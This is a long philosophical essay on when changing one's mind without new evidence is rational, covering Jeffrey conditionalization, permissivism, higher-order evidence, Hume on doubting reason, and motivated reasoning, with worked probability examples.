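Richard Jeffrey questioned whether rational changes of belief have to come from conditionalization at all. Suppose Omar finds a scarf and sees it by candlelight. He becomes 70% confident that it is green, although he could not name any fact of which he has become certain. If he thinks a green scarf would be his sister's with probability 0.9, and a scarf of another colour with probability 0.2, his credence that it is hers should become

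0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This rule, now called Jeffrey conditionalization, assumes that looking at the scarf changes Omar's opinion of its colour but not his opinion of which scarves his sister owns. Jeffrey did not think every rational change had to follow even this rule. The usual betting argument for conditionalization assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how a person will respond to each piece of evidence. But a person who does not yet know what she will make of a surprising argument has no plan for responding to it that the bookmaker could exploit.

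Jeffrey called this view radical probabilism. It allows a credence to change by almost any amount, with or without an observation, as long as the person did not expect it, on average, to rise or fall. Abram Demski argues that the view suits logical uncertainty especially well, because people can rarely predict the result of a line of thought before they follow it.

On Demski's reading, the freedom to change beliefs in almost any way doesn't permit the effects of LSQ. A radical probabilist doesn't trust whatever she happens to believe next. She trusts the result of a process that she considers a good way to think, and a drug would interrupt that process. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to trust the credences that its own algorithm will produce, which might differ from the computer's output if the hardware failed.

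Demski acknowledges that the axioms do not imply this reading. They also don't determine which processes deserve trust, and two people can satisfy them without trusting each other. Radical probabilism therefore allows Ines to change her mind overnight, but she still has to decide whether a night of thinking improves her judgment or only tires her.

### Observers who can compute more

The martingale property concerns what a thinker can foresee for herself, and someone else may foresee more. A friend who knows the birthday problem can predict that Nadia's credence will rise from 6% to about 51% once she does the calculation, and he could win money from her by betting on that rise. His advantage does not show that her 6% was irrational, just as a friend's peeking at a coin would not show that her 0.5 credence in heads was irrational.

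Similarly, a computer much more powerful than the permitted traders could profit by calculating a logical inductor's future prices, but that would not count against the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a human comparison, in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to think you won't, and vice versa. The best you can do is stay so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side you will be on, though your friend can find out by reading the scanner at ten.

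Whether a correct prediction of a thinker's change of mind counts against her depends on what the predictor had to do to make it. Suppose Nadia's friend has watched her guess the answers to forty puzzles about coincidences, and her credence rose each time she did the calculation. He can now predict the next rise without doing any mathematics. Nadia could have noticed the pattern as easily as he did, so she should now start with a higher guess. She should be more worried if he can predict her changes of mind just by asking which answer she would like to be true.

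## Weighing the same evidence again

Tom, the history enthusiast who changed his mind about Amelia Earhart in the middle of June, went over evidence he already knew and judged it differently, without proving anything or thinking of a new theory. Suppose this evidence includes islanders' reports, written down decades later, of an American woman in Japanese custody. Leaving the reports aside, Tom thinks a crash is four times as likely as capture. At first he thinks the reports are twice as probable if the Japanese captured her as if she crashed, so his odds on capture are 1 to 2 and his credence is one third. By mid-June he has come to trust old memories more, though he has learned nothing new about the islanders or about memory. He now puts the likelihood ratio at 8 instead of 2, which makes his odds 2 to 1 and his credence two thirds.

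In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023) treats open-mindedness as a virtue and fickleness as a vice, and says an open-minded person may change her mind when she meets "a new interpretation of old facts". It is hard to say when a new interpretation is better than the old one and not just different.

Bayesians describe Tom's change as a change in his prior. A prior in this sense is a set of standards for judging evidence. It determines how confident a person would be in any claim, given any body of evidence, and she gets her actual credences by conditioning it on everything she has learned. Tom's credence doubled while his evidence stayed the same, so his prior must have changed. The norm against changing credences without new evidence therefore implies that he should have kept his prior.

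### Arguments for keeping the same prior

In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, Ye lists several arguments for the norm and considers most of them easy to resist. One is the argument from Ana's evening without news, that conditioning on something trivial changes nothing. Ye answers that this argument works for only some formulations of conditionalization. Suppose the rule says only that a person's credences at any moment should equal her prior given her total evidence. Tom can then obey the rule all month, even if he has one prior until 15 June and another afterwards.

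Another argument is that people need stable beliefs to carry out long-term plans. This is true, but some beliefs have no plans depending on them, and the harm from unstable beliefs is practical. Woodard separates the practical question from the epistemic one with the example of Anya, who receives $100 every time she sincerely changes her mind about some theoretical question. She profits by changing it as often as she can, but the more she does so, the worse her beliefs become as a guide to the truth.

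The argument from accuracy is harder to answer. If a person has credence p in a claim, the squared error she expects from adopting some credence q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. She therefore expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other. Philosophers call accuracy measures with this feature strictly proper. On 15 June, Tom expects a squared error of 0.22 if he stays at one third and 0.33 if he moves to two thirds, so moving looks like a mistake.

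On 16 June, however, the same formula favours two thirds. It compares credences using whichever prior Tom has at the time, and cannot show which prior is better. It gives him no reason to change his mind while he still trusts his old standards, but someone who reconsiders has usually begun to doubt them.

### One rational response or several

Uniqueness is the claim that there is only one rational response to any body of evidence. If it is true, Tom's two priors cannot both be rational. Hedden defends Uniqueness in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that a person who thinks other credences would have been just as rational on her evidence has to regard her own as arbitrary, an accident of her history or psychology. He also argues that evidence cannot support the same claim to two different degrees at once.

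One objection is that reasonable jurors disagree about the same case. Hedden replies that their total evidence differs, because they bring different memories and background knowledge to the same testimony. A juror can also be less than ideally rational without being foolish.

Sometimes considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power favour different theories, and no single way of weighing them is best. Hedden thinks a person should then adopt the whole range of credences that the acceptable weightings produce instead of choosing one. If 2 and 8 are the lowest and highest defensible ratios for the islanders' reports, Tom should have held the whole range of credences from one third to two thirds all month.

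If Uniqueness is true, Tom did not move from one fully rational credence to another. It doesn't follow that he should have left his belief alone. If his first credence was the mistake, thinking again was a way to correct it.

The opposing view, permissivism, holds that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response. Titelbaum and Kopec argue in *Plausible Permissivism* that unless evidence proves or refutes a claim, it supports the claim only relative to someone's standards. One reason they give is that people may rationally have different goals when they inquire. Another involves the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and people first observe it before some future date, or if it is blue and they do not. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. A single correct standard would have to favour "green" over "grue" for predicting the colour of emeralds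 first seen after that date. But people could not learn from experience which words to favour, because they would need to know that before they could tell what their experience supported.

Permissivism does not have to allow every belief. The philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times, never found them rotten, and has no other information. Suppes thought it would be unreasonable for the man to think the next grapes have a 2/3 probability of being rotten, but could not say which probability would be best. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that a permissivist can likewise reject absurd standards, such as one that supports 2/3 here, without rejecting all standards but one.

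The claim that two historians may rationally disagree about Earhart does not imply that one historian may hold first one view and then the other. Many permissivists think that each person's standards leave her only one rational option. In *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism*, Jackson (2019) defends the stronger claim that a single person can have several. In an example from Igor Douven, a juror concludes that Smith is guilty because this is the best explanation of the evidence she has thought of. Then, in a flash of insight, she sees that the guilt of Smith's butler would explain it better. Rationality does not require flashes of insight, so without one she could have gone on rationally believing that Smith did it.

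This is a good reason to think that the same evidence can leave one person with two rational options. But the juror noticed a better explanation, while Tom noticed nothing, so her case does not show that a person can weigh everything she has noticed in two different ways and be rational both times.

### Beliefs at a moment and reasoning over time

If one person may have several options, permissivists have to explain why she should not keep switching between them. They could appeal to a norm that requires her beliefs to fit together over time. Hedden denies that any such norm is fundamental. He compares Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal, with a conference whose speakers hold the same range of views. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden attributes this to the speakers having different evidence from one another, while Frank's evidence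 stays the same all day.

The main argument for this view uses puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans and destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller, but we need to know only the Los Angeles copy's evidence to work out what she should believe. Hedden concludes that what people ought to believe depends on their current mental state, and that their earlier beliefs matter only through their effects on that state. If there is one correct prior and a person always conditions it on her total evidence, her credences will change only when her evidence does, even if no norm requires them to be stable.

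A bookmaker can still take money from someone whose credences shift, but Hedden does not think this proves her irrational. Her earlier and later selves are like the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what she judges best, but together they do worse than they could have.

Hedden also describes a fallback for people who reject Uniqueness. They can say that nobody should be disposed or plan to replace her present credences with others, although she may occasionally do so. This fits Tom and Fran fairly well, since Fran seems to have such a disposition and Tom does not. But it does not explain what is wrong with the disposition if every belief it leads to is rational.

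Titelbaum, who rejects Uniqueness, thinks changing a belief without new evidence is a problem when it disrupts reasoning. A person's reasoning fails if she loses a premise before she reaches the conclusion, which can happen when a belief changes without her noticing. Deliberate reconsideration is itself a form of reasoning, and Titelbaum considers it no more dangerous than other forms.

Woodard uses the word "jumping" for changes of belief that involve no reasoning, conscious or unconscious, and gives an example that is awkward for Hedden. Wendy jumps on a whim to what happens to be the one rational credence, while Cal reasons carefully to a slightly wrong one. If only their present credences matter, Wendy is rational and Cal is not, which seems backwards. A defender of Hedden's view can say that Cal has an excuse, because he is generally disposed to follow his evidence. Podgorski (2016)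 instead defends norms that apply over time to processes such as reasoning. On this approach, we should judge Tom's change of mind largely by how he reconsidered.

### Changing a prior in order to learn

Ye offers a reason to change priors that is compatible with strictly proper accuracy measures. A person can care about the accuracy of her later credences as well as her present ones. Suppose a restaurant serves a salad that is worth 1 to you and an unfamiliar soup that is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. If you visit only once, the salad is the better choice. If you will come back next week, choosing the salad both times is worth 2 in total, but starting with the soup is worth 3 on average, because you will order it again only if you liked it.

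Suppose you have credence 1/2 in each of two possibilities. God promises to tell you which is true if you first change your credences to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors instead of averaging them and puts a minus sign in front, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Choice | Expected score now | Expected score later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
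| Switch to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

Switching loses 1/18 now and gains 1/2 later. It would be worthwhile even if God might break the promise and leave you with your new credences, as long as the chance of getting an answer was above one in five.

Outside such stories, the argument works only if switching makes new information more likely. Ye gives two reasons to think it does. Research on motivated reasoning indicates that people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their beliefs than in arguments for them, so someone who switches sides may see the flaws in her old view more clearly. And a scientist who believes a theory will run experiments in the hope of confirming it, while one who is neutral may not bother to test it. Ye accepts that switching won't make new information more likely if little remains to be learned, or if the information will arrive whatever the person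 believes.

The reason about experiments concerns new observations, which thinking alone does not provide. The other reason does apply to thinking, but a person who finds it easier to see the flaws in her old view will also find it harder to see the flaws in her new one.

An evidentialist, who holds that beliefs should fit the evidence, has a more basic objection. The benefit of switching is no reason to think either possibility more likely, because God could have made the same offer for a switch to 2/3 and 1/3, and you would have had just as good a reason to accept. Ye replies that the argument is for people who judge beliefs by their consequences for accuracy. Ye adds that it is compatible with a "dynamic evidentialism", on which departures from the evidence become rarer as an inquiry goes on and there is less left to learn. Some machine-learning algorithms similarly try random actions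 often at first and less often later. Dynamic evidentialism limits how often a person may depart from her evidence, but does not make any particular departure fit it. Nor is it a defence of Tom, who changed his mind because he came to think capture more likely, not because he hoped to learn something by switching.

### Why Fran is worse than Tom

Uniqueness does not explain why Fran's daily changes of mind seem worse than Tom's single one. Woodard supposes that the evidence for the two theories is evenly balanced, so the only rational response is to suspend judgment. Tom and Fran then both respond irrationally on every day of the month, yet Fran still seems less rational. A rule against repeatedly reopening settled questions does not explain the difference either. If Fran had reconsidered every day and always reached the same conclusion, she would have wasted some time, but we would not have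 trusted her less.

On Woodard's Ratifiable Reasoning account, each time Fran reverses her view, she gets more evidence that she will not settle on an answer and is unreliable on this question. Once she has enough of this higher-order evidence, she should stop reconsidering and suspend judgment. A belief can also be faulty because it is not ratifiable, meaning the person does not expect to keep endorsing it. If Fran expects to reject today's belief tomorrow without new evidence about Earhart, she has no good reason to favour today's opinion over tomorrow's.

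A simple model shows how fast evidence of unreliability can build up. Suppose Fran starts with credence 0.9 that she is good at this question and credence 0.1 that she is guessing. Each fresh review has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer if she is good, compared with 50% if she is guessing. Assuming the reviews are independent, the probability of one answer followed by the opposite one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if she is good and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if she is guessing. The likelihood ratio for each such pair is therefore 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

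| Reviews so far, with the answer changing each time | Credence that she is good at the question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.13 |

Tom stops after two reviews, so he can still think he is probably good at the question. Woodard compares him to someone who got one of two basketball trivia questions wrong. By 6 June, Fran should think she is probably guessing. Real reviews are not independent, so the figures are only a rough guide.

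Under the model, Tom also needs a reason to think his second review was better than his first. If the two were equally reliable, he has no more reason to believe the second than the first. Woodard suggests that he will often have such a reason, because people tend to be more careful when they reconsider for the first time. They usually take into account everything they considered before and something more, and they may have become more skilled or more aware of their biases. If Tom thinks his first review had a 70% chance of being right and his second 90%, his odds on the second answer should be 9 to 1 divided by 7 to 3, or about 4 to 1.

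A belief can be stable without being reliable. Woodard describes Nat, who has often wavered about whether God exists. Nat knows that if he comes to believe in God this time, he will join a monastery, where he will have strong practical reasons never to change his mind. His belief would then be ratifiable, but he would have as much reason as before to doubt his judgment, given his history of wavering.

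Woodard exempts people who have good reason to think that they are improving each time. They can have such a reason when the evidence is so complicated that every review turns up something new, as when people listen to a murder-mystery podcast again and catch details they had missed. A good track record can also justify repeated changes. Woodard cites studies in which students who reconsidered and changed a test answer were more likely to end up with the right one, contrary to the common advice to stick with a first answer. Without such a record, a person who is sure that her next change of mind will be her last is like a gambler who has lost many times and expects to win on the next pull of the slot machine.

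The exemption for new details covers people who do more than weigh the same considerations again. They can say what they noticed, and other people can check whether it matters. The exemption did not cover Fran for most of June, because after a certain point she noticed nothing new. Woodard does not name the day Fran became irrational, and allows that there may be no exact day.

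## Treating one's own persuasion as evidence

Fran reversed her view of Earhart's death so many times that she had good evidence that she was a poor judge of it. Someone who has changed her mind only once has no such record, but she can still ask how often arguments of this kind convince her of falsehoods. The answer affects how much a surprising argument should change her view.

### The odds rule

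Ines gives a surprising claim a credence of 0.01. Then she thinks of an argument for it and finds the argument convincing. If she took it at face value, her credence would go to nearly 1. But bad arguments have convinced her before. She can allow for this by treating the fact that she is convinced as evidence, with a likelihood ratio like any other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of her becoming convinced if the claim is true) / (chance of her becoming convinced if it is false).

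Her old odds are 1 to 99. Suppose she has a 0.8 chance of becoming convinced if the claim is true. Her chance of becoming convinced if it is false depends on the subject and on how carefully she checks. The table applies the rule to 1,000 claims like this one, 10 of which are true.

| What convinces Ines | Chance of this if the claim is false | True claims that convince her | False claims that convince her | New credence |
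|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rough argument in her own field | 0.1 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| A clever argument in a field she has never studied | 0.5 | 8 | 495 | 1.6% |
| A carefully checked proof | 0.001 | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The rough argument is eight times as likely to convince her if the claim is true as if it is false, but the claim remains improbable because false claims outnumber true ones by 99 to 1. For the same reason, checks that let through only one false claim in a thousand justify a credence of 89%, not 99.9%.

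If Ines looks for a convincing argument and fails to find one, her credence should fall, from 0.01 to about 0.002 with the figures in the first row. If she raised her credence after every success and left it unchanged after every failure, it would rise on average, and a bookmaker could profit from that.

Ines has to estimate these chances from her record with similar arguments, not from the argument itself. If she reasons that the argument is sound and so could not have convinced her of something false, she has assumed what she set out to test. She also has to allow for how she came across the argument, since people who look for support for a claim often find some even when the claim is false.

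### Errors in long arguments

A long argument gives Ines more opportunities to go wrong. If it has twenty steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that they are all sound is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With a hundred steps it is 37%.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume makes a similar point about adding up accounts. Nobody thinks the total of a very long sum is more than probable. But anyone can break the sum down into additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Hume concludes that even the simplest addition is open to some doubt.

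He also mentions a remedy used by merchants, who arrange their accounts to make the total more trustworthy than their accountant's skill alone would. Ines can similarly check her argument by a different method. If the second check catches nine out of ten faulty steps, each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the chance that all twenty are sound rises to 98%.

### Doubts about doubts

Hume argues that doubts of this kind, if we followed them to the end, would destroy every belief. We ought to correct each judgment by considering how often we have been wrong. But this correction is also a judgment that may be mistaken, so we ought to doubt it too, then doubt that doubt, and so on. Hume thinks each new doubt weakens the original belief, even if we decide that our earlier judgment was right. He concludes that no belief would remain, because nothing finite can survive an endless series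 of reductions.

If each doubt removed a tenth of Ines's remaining confidence, 22 doubts would take her from certainty to below 10%. But an endless series of doubts could also leave most of her confidence intact, if their effects shrank fast enough. If the first doubt removed 10% of her confidence, the second 1% of what was left, the third 0.1%, and so on, her confidence would never fall below 89%.

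Hume also overlooks that an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as well as too high. Suppose Ines thinks that 90% of her proofs are correct, then doubts her estimate. If the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, the average is still 90%, and her credence in her latest proof should not change. The doubt matters only if she has reason to think she errs in one direction, and she may be underestimating herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence notes that such evidence can confirm a belief as well as defeat it. For example, a forecaster who discovers that 85% of the events she called 70% likely have happened should become more confident in her forecasts.

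Hume's own description of mathematicians supports this reply. A mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over his proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it.

Hume did not expect his argument to turn anyone into a sceptic. He says that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that after one or two rounds the doubts become too strained to influence us. He takes this to show that belief is more like feeling than reasoning. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, most philosophers have treated the argument harshly, and David Stove ranked it among the worst ever to deceive "a man of genius". But its starting point is sound, because nobody should be completely certain of a proof as soon as she finds it.

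It is harder to say how someone should respond to strong evidence that *all* her thinking is unreliable, since she would have to use that thinking to respond. In an interview with the website 3:16 AM, David Christensen imagines a drug that gives people wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid such beliefs. He answers "It beats me" when asked what a person who has taken it should believe.

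### Should someone who reasoned correctly back down?

Christensen is clearer about cases in which the doubt is limited. The odds rule takes into account that Ines is convinced but leaves out the argument that convinced her. If the argument is sound, leaving it out seems to waste good evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether she should set the argument aside.

In one of Christensen's examples, a volunteer drinks some coffee and then solves a logic puzzle. From the premises that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, she correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell her that the coffee contained a drug. It affects 80% of people, who feel normal but almost always get such puzzles wrong.

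Christensen thinks the volunteer's confidence should drop sharply, even if she is one of the lucky 20%. She should not bet heavily on her answer, and a doctor who had drunk the same coffee should not prescribe a dose for a critically ill patient without asking a colleague to check it. The volunteer also cannot argue that her answer is right and she must therefore be immune, because volunteers affected by the drug find their own answers just as obvious. Christensen concludes that she has to "bracket" her reasons, or set them aside to at least some extent. Some philosophers think she should be no more than 20% confident, while others think she should remain completely confident.

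Christensen admits that bracketing has a drawback. The facts of the puzzle guarantee that the volunteer's answer is correct, but she is not allowed to rely on them, even though a sober friend with the same information is. Bracketing does help people who have made a mistake. For example, a doctor who learns that he has been awake for 36 hours and rechecks his diagnosis may save a patient from the wrong treatment.

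Thomas Kelly objects that bracketing makes it too easy to be rational. Someone could reason terribly, then reduce her confidence because of self-doubt, and none of her earlier mistakes would count against her. Christensen replies that she would still be less rational than someone who had done every step properly.

Bracketing also seems to conflict with conditionalization. On Sunday, a scientist is confident that if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, her theory is true, whether or not someone drugs her breakfast. On Monday, she gets that result and learns that someone did drug her breakfast. Christensen thinks she should not be confident in the theory now, although neither fact counts against the theory. He allows that a better account of how people keep track of time might remove the conflict. Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst have argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order,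 which might make such conflicts very common. Elmitt (2026) argues that this worry comes from confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that correct reasoning can still justify a belief after the thinker gets evidence that the reasoning was faulty. Suppose a mountaineer has checked her anchor and rope several times when she learns that the thin air may be impairing her reasoning. One rule requires her to believe what her observations support, and they still support the belief that the anchor is safe. Another requires her to give up any belief that she probably formed badly. She can't follow both. A third rule might determine which takes priority, but she could also get evidence that she was misapplying it, and would then need a fourth.

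The series of rules either never ends or stops at a rule that no evidence of error can override. But if one rule can be like this, perhaps the ordinary rules of reasoning can be too. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can remain rational despite strong evidence that it is flawed. The mountaineer would still deserve criticism for ignoring the warning, because people who ignore such warnings tend to end up with false beliefs. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that the main argument does not affect every theory on which self-doubt can undermine a belief.

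In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum starts from the premise that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it, a state philosophers call akrasia. Suppose there were a rule that you should believe whatever an authority tells you, and an authority told you that rationality forbids believing authorities. Following the rule would make you akratic, so the rule needs an exception. Titelbaum argues that other rules, such as trusting one's senses or accepting what one's beliefs imply, need similar exceptions to stop them from undermining one another.

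The result is the fixed-point thesis, which says that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality, however misleading the evidence. Titelbaum concludes that when equally rational and well-informed people disagree, whoever originally judged the shared evidence correctly should not change their mind. Christensen, by contrast, thinks that if two equally reliable friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45, each should become about equally confident in the two answers.

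*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes the thesis. Rational beliefs about any other subject can be false, so it is natural to think that rational beliefs about rationality can be false too. But anyone who accepts this must either allow some cases of akrasia or deny that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone.

Lasonen-Aarnio's view does allow akrasia. Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, could be confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Sophie Horowitz objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a pilot who reasoned this way on flight after flight could count each conclusion as a success and eventually become sure that altitude never affects her. Titelbaum's view avoids this problem, but it lets a pilot dismiss the warning about hypoxia because her sums happen to be right, which looks dogmatic.

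Neither view helps Aisha much while she is flying. If someone advises her to stay confident provided she reasoned correctly, she will think she is following the advice whether or not she has hypoxia. Lasonen-Aarnio and Titelbaum may be right about which beliefs the evidence supports, but a person who cannot tell whether she has made a mistake needs to consider how often people in her position make one.

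However, bracketing can go too far. If Ines had to give up every belief she could not defend without relying on the beliefs in question, she would lose all her moral beliefs, because she cannot test them without making moral judgments. Christensen and Katia Vavova avoid this result with a weaker requirement, that she should revise a belief if she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, but not merely because she could be.

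### Rejecting a premise

Ines can also respond to a surprising argument by concluding that one of its premises is false, even if she cannot tell which. This is called the Moorean reply, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Some of Hume's principles implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in his hand existed. Moore answered that he did know it, so at least one of the principles was false.

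Suppose Ines has credence 0.82 that every step of the twenty-step argument is sound and 0.01 that its conclusion is true, and at first sees no connection between the two. Then she realizes that if every step is sound, the conclusion must be true.

| Possibility | Before she sees the connection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is sound and the conclusion is true | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Every step is sound and the conclusion is false | 0.812 | 0 |
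| Some step is faulty and the conclusion is true | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Some step is faulty and the conclusion is false | 0.178 | 0.95 |

Her credence in the conclusion rises from 1% to about 5%, while her credence that every step is sound falls from 82% to about 4%. The odds rule gives the same answer if she would always find the argument convincing when the conclusion is true and has an 18% chance of doing so when it is false. If the chance of a faulty step were one in 10,000 instead, her credence in the conclusion would rise to 99%. Roughly, she should come to think the conclusion more likely than not only if she initially thought a fault in the argument was less likely than the conclusion.

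The reply is therefore only as well justified as Ines's initial credence. Someone who is far too sure of her opinions can use it to dismiss almost any argument against them. Frege had spent years on his system for mathematics when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction in it. Frege could have assumed that Russell had made a mistake, but the derivation was so short that a hidden mistake was very unlikely, and he accepted it.

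### Arguments one cannot assess

Ines can't use the length of an argument in this way if she doesn't know the subject well enough to judge the steps. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander recommends ignoring some arguments that one can't judge.

When Alexander was young, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, seemed obviously correct to him. Then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. A reader convinced by five theories that contradict one another has been convinced by at least four false ones.

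Alexander concludes that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so one should keep one's old credence, which in this case meant trusting professors of archaeology. Alexander applies this policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, but thinks most people should use it more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

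Alexander also describes refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. The odds rule does not support this refusal, because a ratio of 1 leaves Ines's credence at 1%, not 0. If the stakes are high enough, 1% can be a good reason to ask an expert.

A person can go wrong either by ignoring arguments or by trusting them. If Ines ignored the arguments for all 1,000 claims in the earlier example, which come from a field she has never studied, she would miss all ten truths. If she accepted every claim whose argument convinced her, she would believe eight of the truths and 495 falsehoods. Alexander accepts that people who take arguments seriously are more likely to fall for terrorism or quack medicine, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Ignoring arguments also preserves whatever a person already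 believes. People in circles where it sounds strange to say that astrology doesn't work could ignore the arguments against it and keep believing in it.

In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler asks whether a person may avoid an argument or experience because it might change her mind. A secret agent about to infiltrate an extremist group may worry that spending time with extremists will soften her opposition to their beliefs. If their company tends to win people over whether or not the beliefs are true, a change of mind would give her little evidence about who is right.

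Schwenkler rejects the policy of always avoiding such risks, because it would prevent people from learning. But always taking them makes sense only if people can reliably tell good arguments from merely tempting ones. Staying wary doesn't fully solve the problem either. People may stop being wary without meaning to, and if they don't, they may end up judging every argument by the beliefs it challenges.

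Schwenkler's own answer is that a person can use a claim as a reason to avoid an experience that would make her reject it if she *knows* the claim is true, but not if she merely believes it. So a researcher who knows that some propaganda is false can justifiably limit her exposure to it, but a conspiracy theorist is not justified in shutting out the news. He will think he is justified, because he thinks he knows the truth. Schwenkler accepts this, and denies that a solution has to show people whether they know something or only think they do.

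The odds rule does not require knowledge, but people may still rely on the beliefs in question when they estimate the chances of being persuaded. An atheist may expect a religious revival to win converts whether or not God exists, and a fundamentalist may expect a course in evolutionary biology to win converts whether or not evolution happened. Each could then set the likelihood ratio at 1 and stay away.

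## How selective thinking imitates insight

A person's wishes can influence which arguments she looks for, how hard she checks them and when she stops. This motivated drift is harder to notice than refusing to hear an argument, which is a cruder way to protect a belief.

### Ten arguments about a café

Leila badly wants to buy a café that she has been offered. Her credence that it would make a profit in its first year is 0.5. She already knows enough to construct ten arguments about this, five on each side, but she has never done so. For example, the long queue every morning is a reason to expect a profit, and a rent rise in June is a reason not to. Suppose the arguments are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the side it supports.

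If Leila counts all ten arguments, the five that double her odds cancel the five that halve them, and she stays at 50%. If she thinks only of the five she likes, her odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and her credence rises to 97%. She has judged each argument correctly, but she treats the five she went looking for as if they were all she could have found.

She could correct this mistake without thinking of the other five arguments. If she would have found five arguments for buying whether or not the café was going to succeed, finding them is no evidence that it will. Being persuaded is likewise no evidence if a false argument would have persuaded her as easily. And if she knows that about ten arguments bear on a question like this but can find only five that favour a profit, the others probably count against it.

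Now suppose Leila thinks of all ten arguments but checks the unwelcome ones harder. Two arguments on each side contain a mistake that makes them worthless. She remembers that the letter about the rent was for the shop next door, finds the other mistake on the unwelcome side, and crosses out both arguments. That leaves five against three, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she had checked both sides equally hard, she would have crossed out two arguments on each side and stayed at 50%.

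She was right about both mistakes she found, and each discovery was an insight. Her belief drifted because she did not look for the two mistakes in the arguments she welcomed. If two of the five unwelcome arguments failed a hard check, about two of the five welcome ones would probably fail it too, so she can allow for those failures without knowing which arguments are flawed.

### When to stop thinking

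Leila might instead take the arguments in whatever order they come to mind and stop when she likes the result. If three of the first four favour a profit, she stops at 80%, although the remaining six would have brought her back to 50%. Stopping this way does no harm by itself, even though it looks like cheating.

A shorter version shows why. Suppose any argument that comes to mind has a 2/3 chance of pointing to a profit if the café will make one, and a 1/3 chance if it won't. Leila considers one argument and stops if it is welcome. If it is unwelcome, she considers one more and then stops either way.

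| Arguments considered | Probability | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
| One, welcome | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two, unwelcome then welcome | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Two, both unwelcome | 5/18 | 1/5 |

Her average final credence is 1/2 × 2/3 + 2/9 × 1/2 + 5/18 × 1/5, which is 1/2, the credence she started with. The rule makes her more likely to finish above 50% than below it, but a fall in her credence is larger than a rise. Any other stopping rule would give the same average, because each new argument has an expected effect of zero when she considers it.

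The harm begins when she leaves out some of the arguments. Suppose she dismisses the first argument as nerves whenever it is unwelcome, and counts only the second. Her final credence then averages 57%, and a friend who knows her habits can predict the average rise.

Stopping early also does harm if welcome arguments come to mind first *because* they are welcome. Three of them, counted at full strength, raise her confidence to 89%, and if she stops there, she never considers the unwelcome ones that could lower it again. She may also stop because she senses an objection coming. That unease is itself a reason for doubt, and she hasn't counted it.

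### Kelly's defence of uneven scrutiny

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly argues that checking unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones can be reasonable at every step, even though it sounds like a vice. Kelly starts with an experiment published in 1979 by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. People who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies, and they tended to move further apart. The participants received new evidence, but people can treat what they already know in the same way.

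The participants examined the studies that went against their views more closely than the others, and many of the faults they found were real. To show why this matters, Kelly uses the example of Cebes, who discusses the soul with Socrates in one of Plato's dialogues. Suppose Cebes is sure that the soul is not immortal, and Socrates gives him an argument that it is. Cebes could reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. Kelly thinks this is usually illegitimate. But Cebes's disbelief might instead make him examine the argument so closely that he finds a word used in two senses, which he would otherwise have missed. He would then be rejecting the argument because of the ambiguity, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortality.

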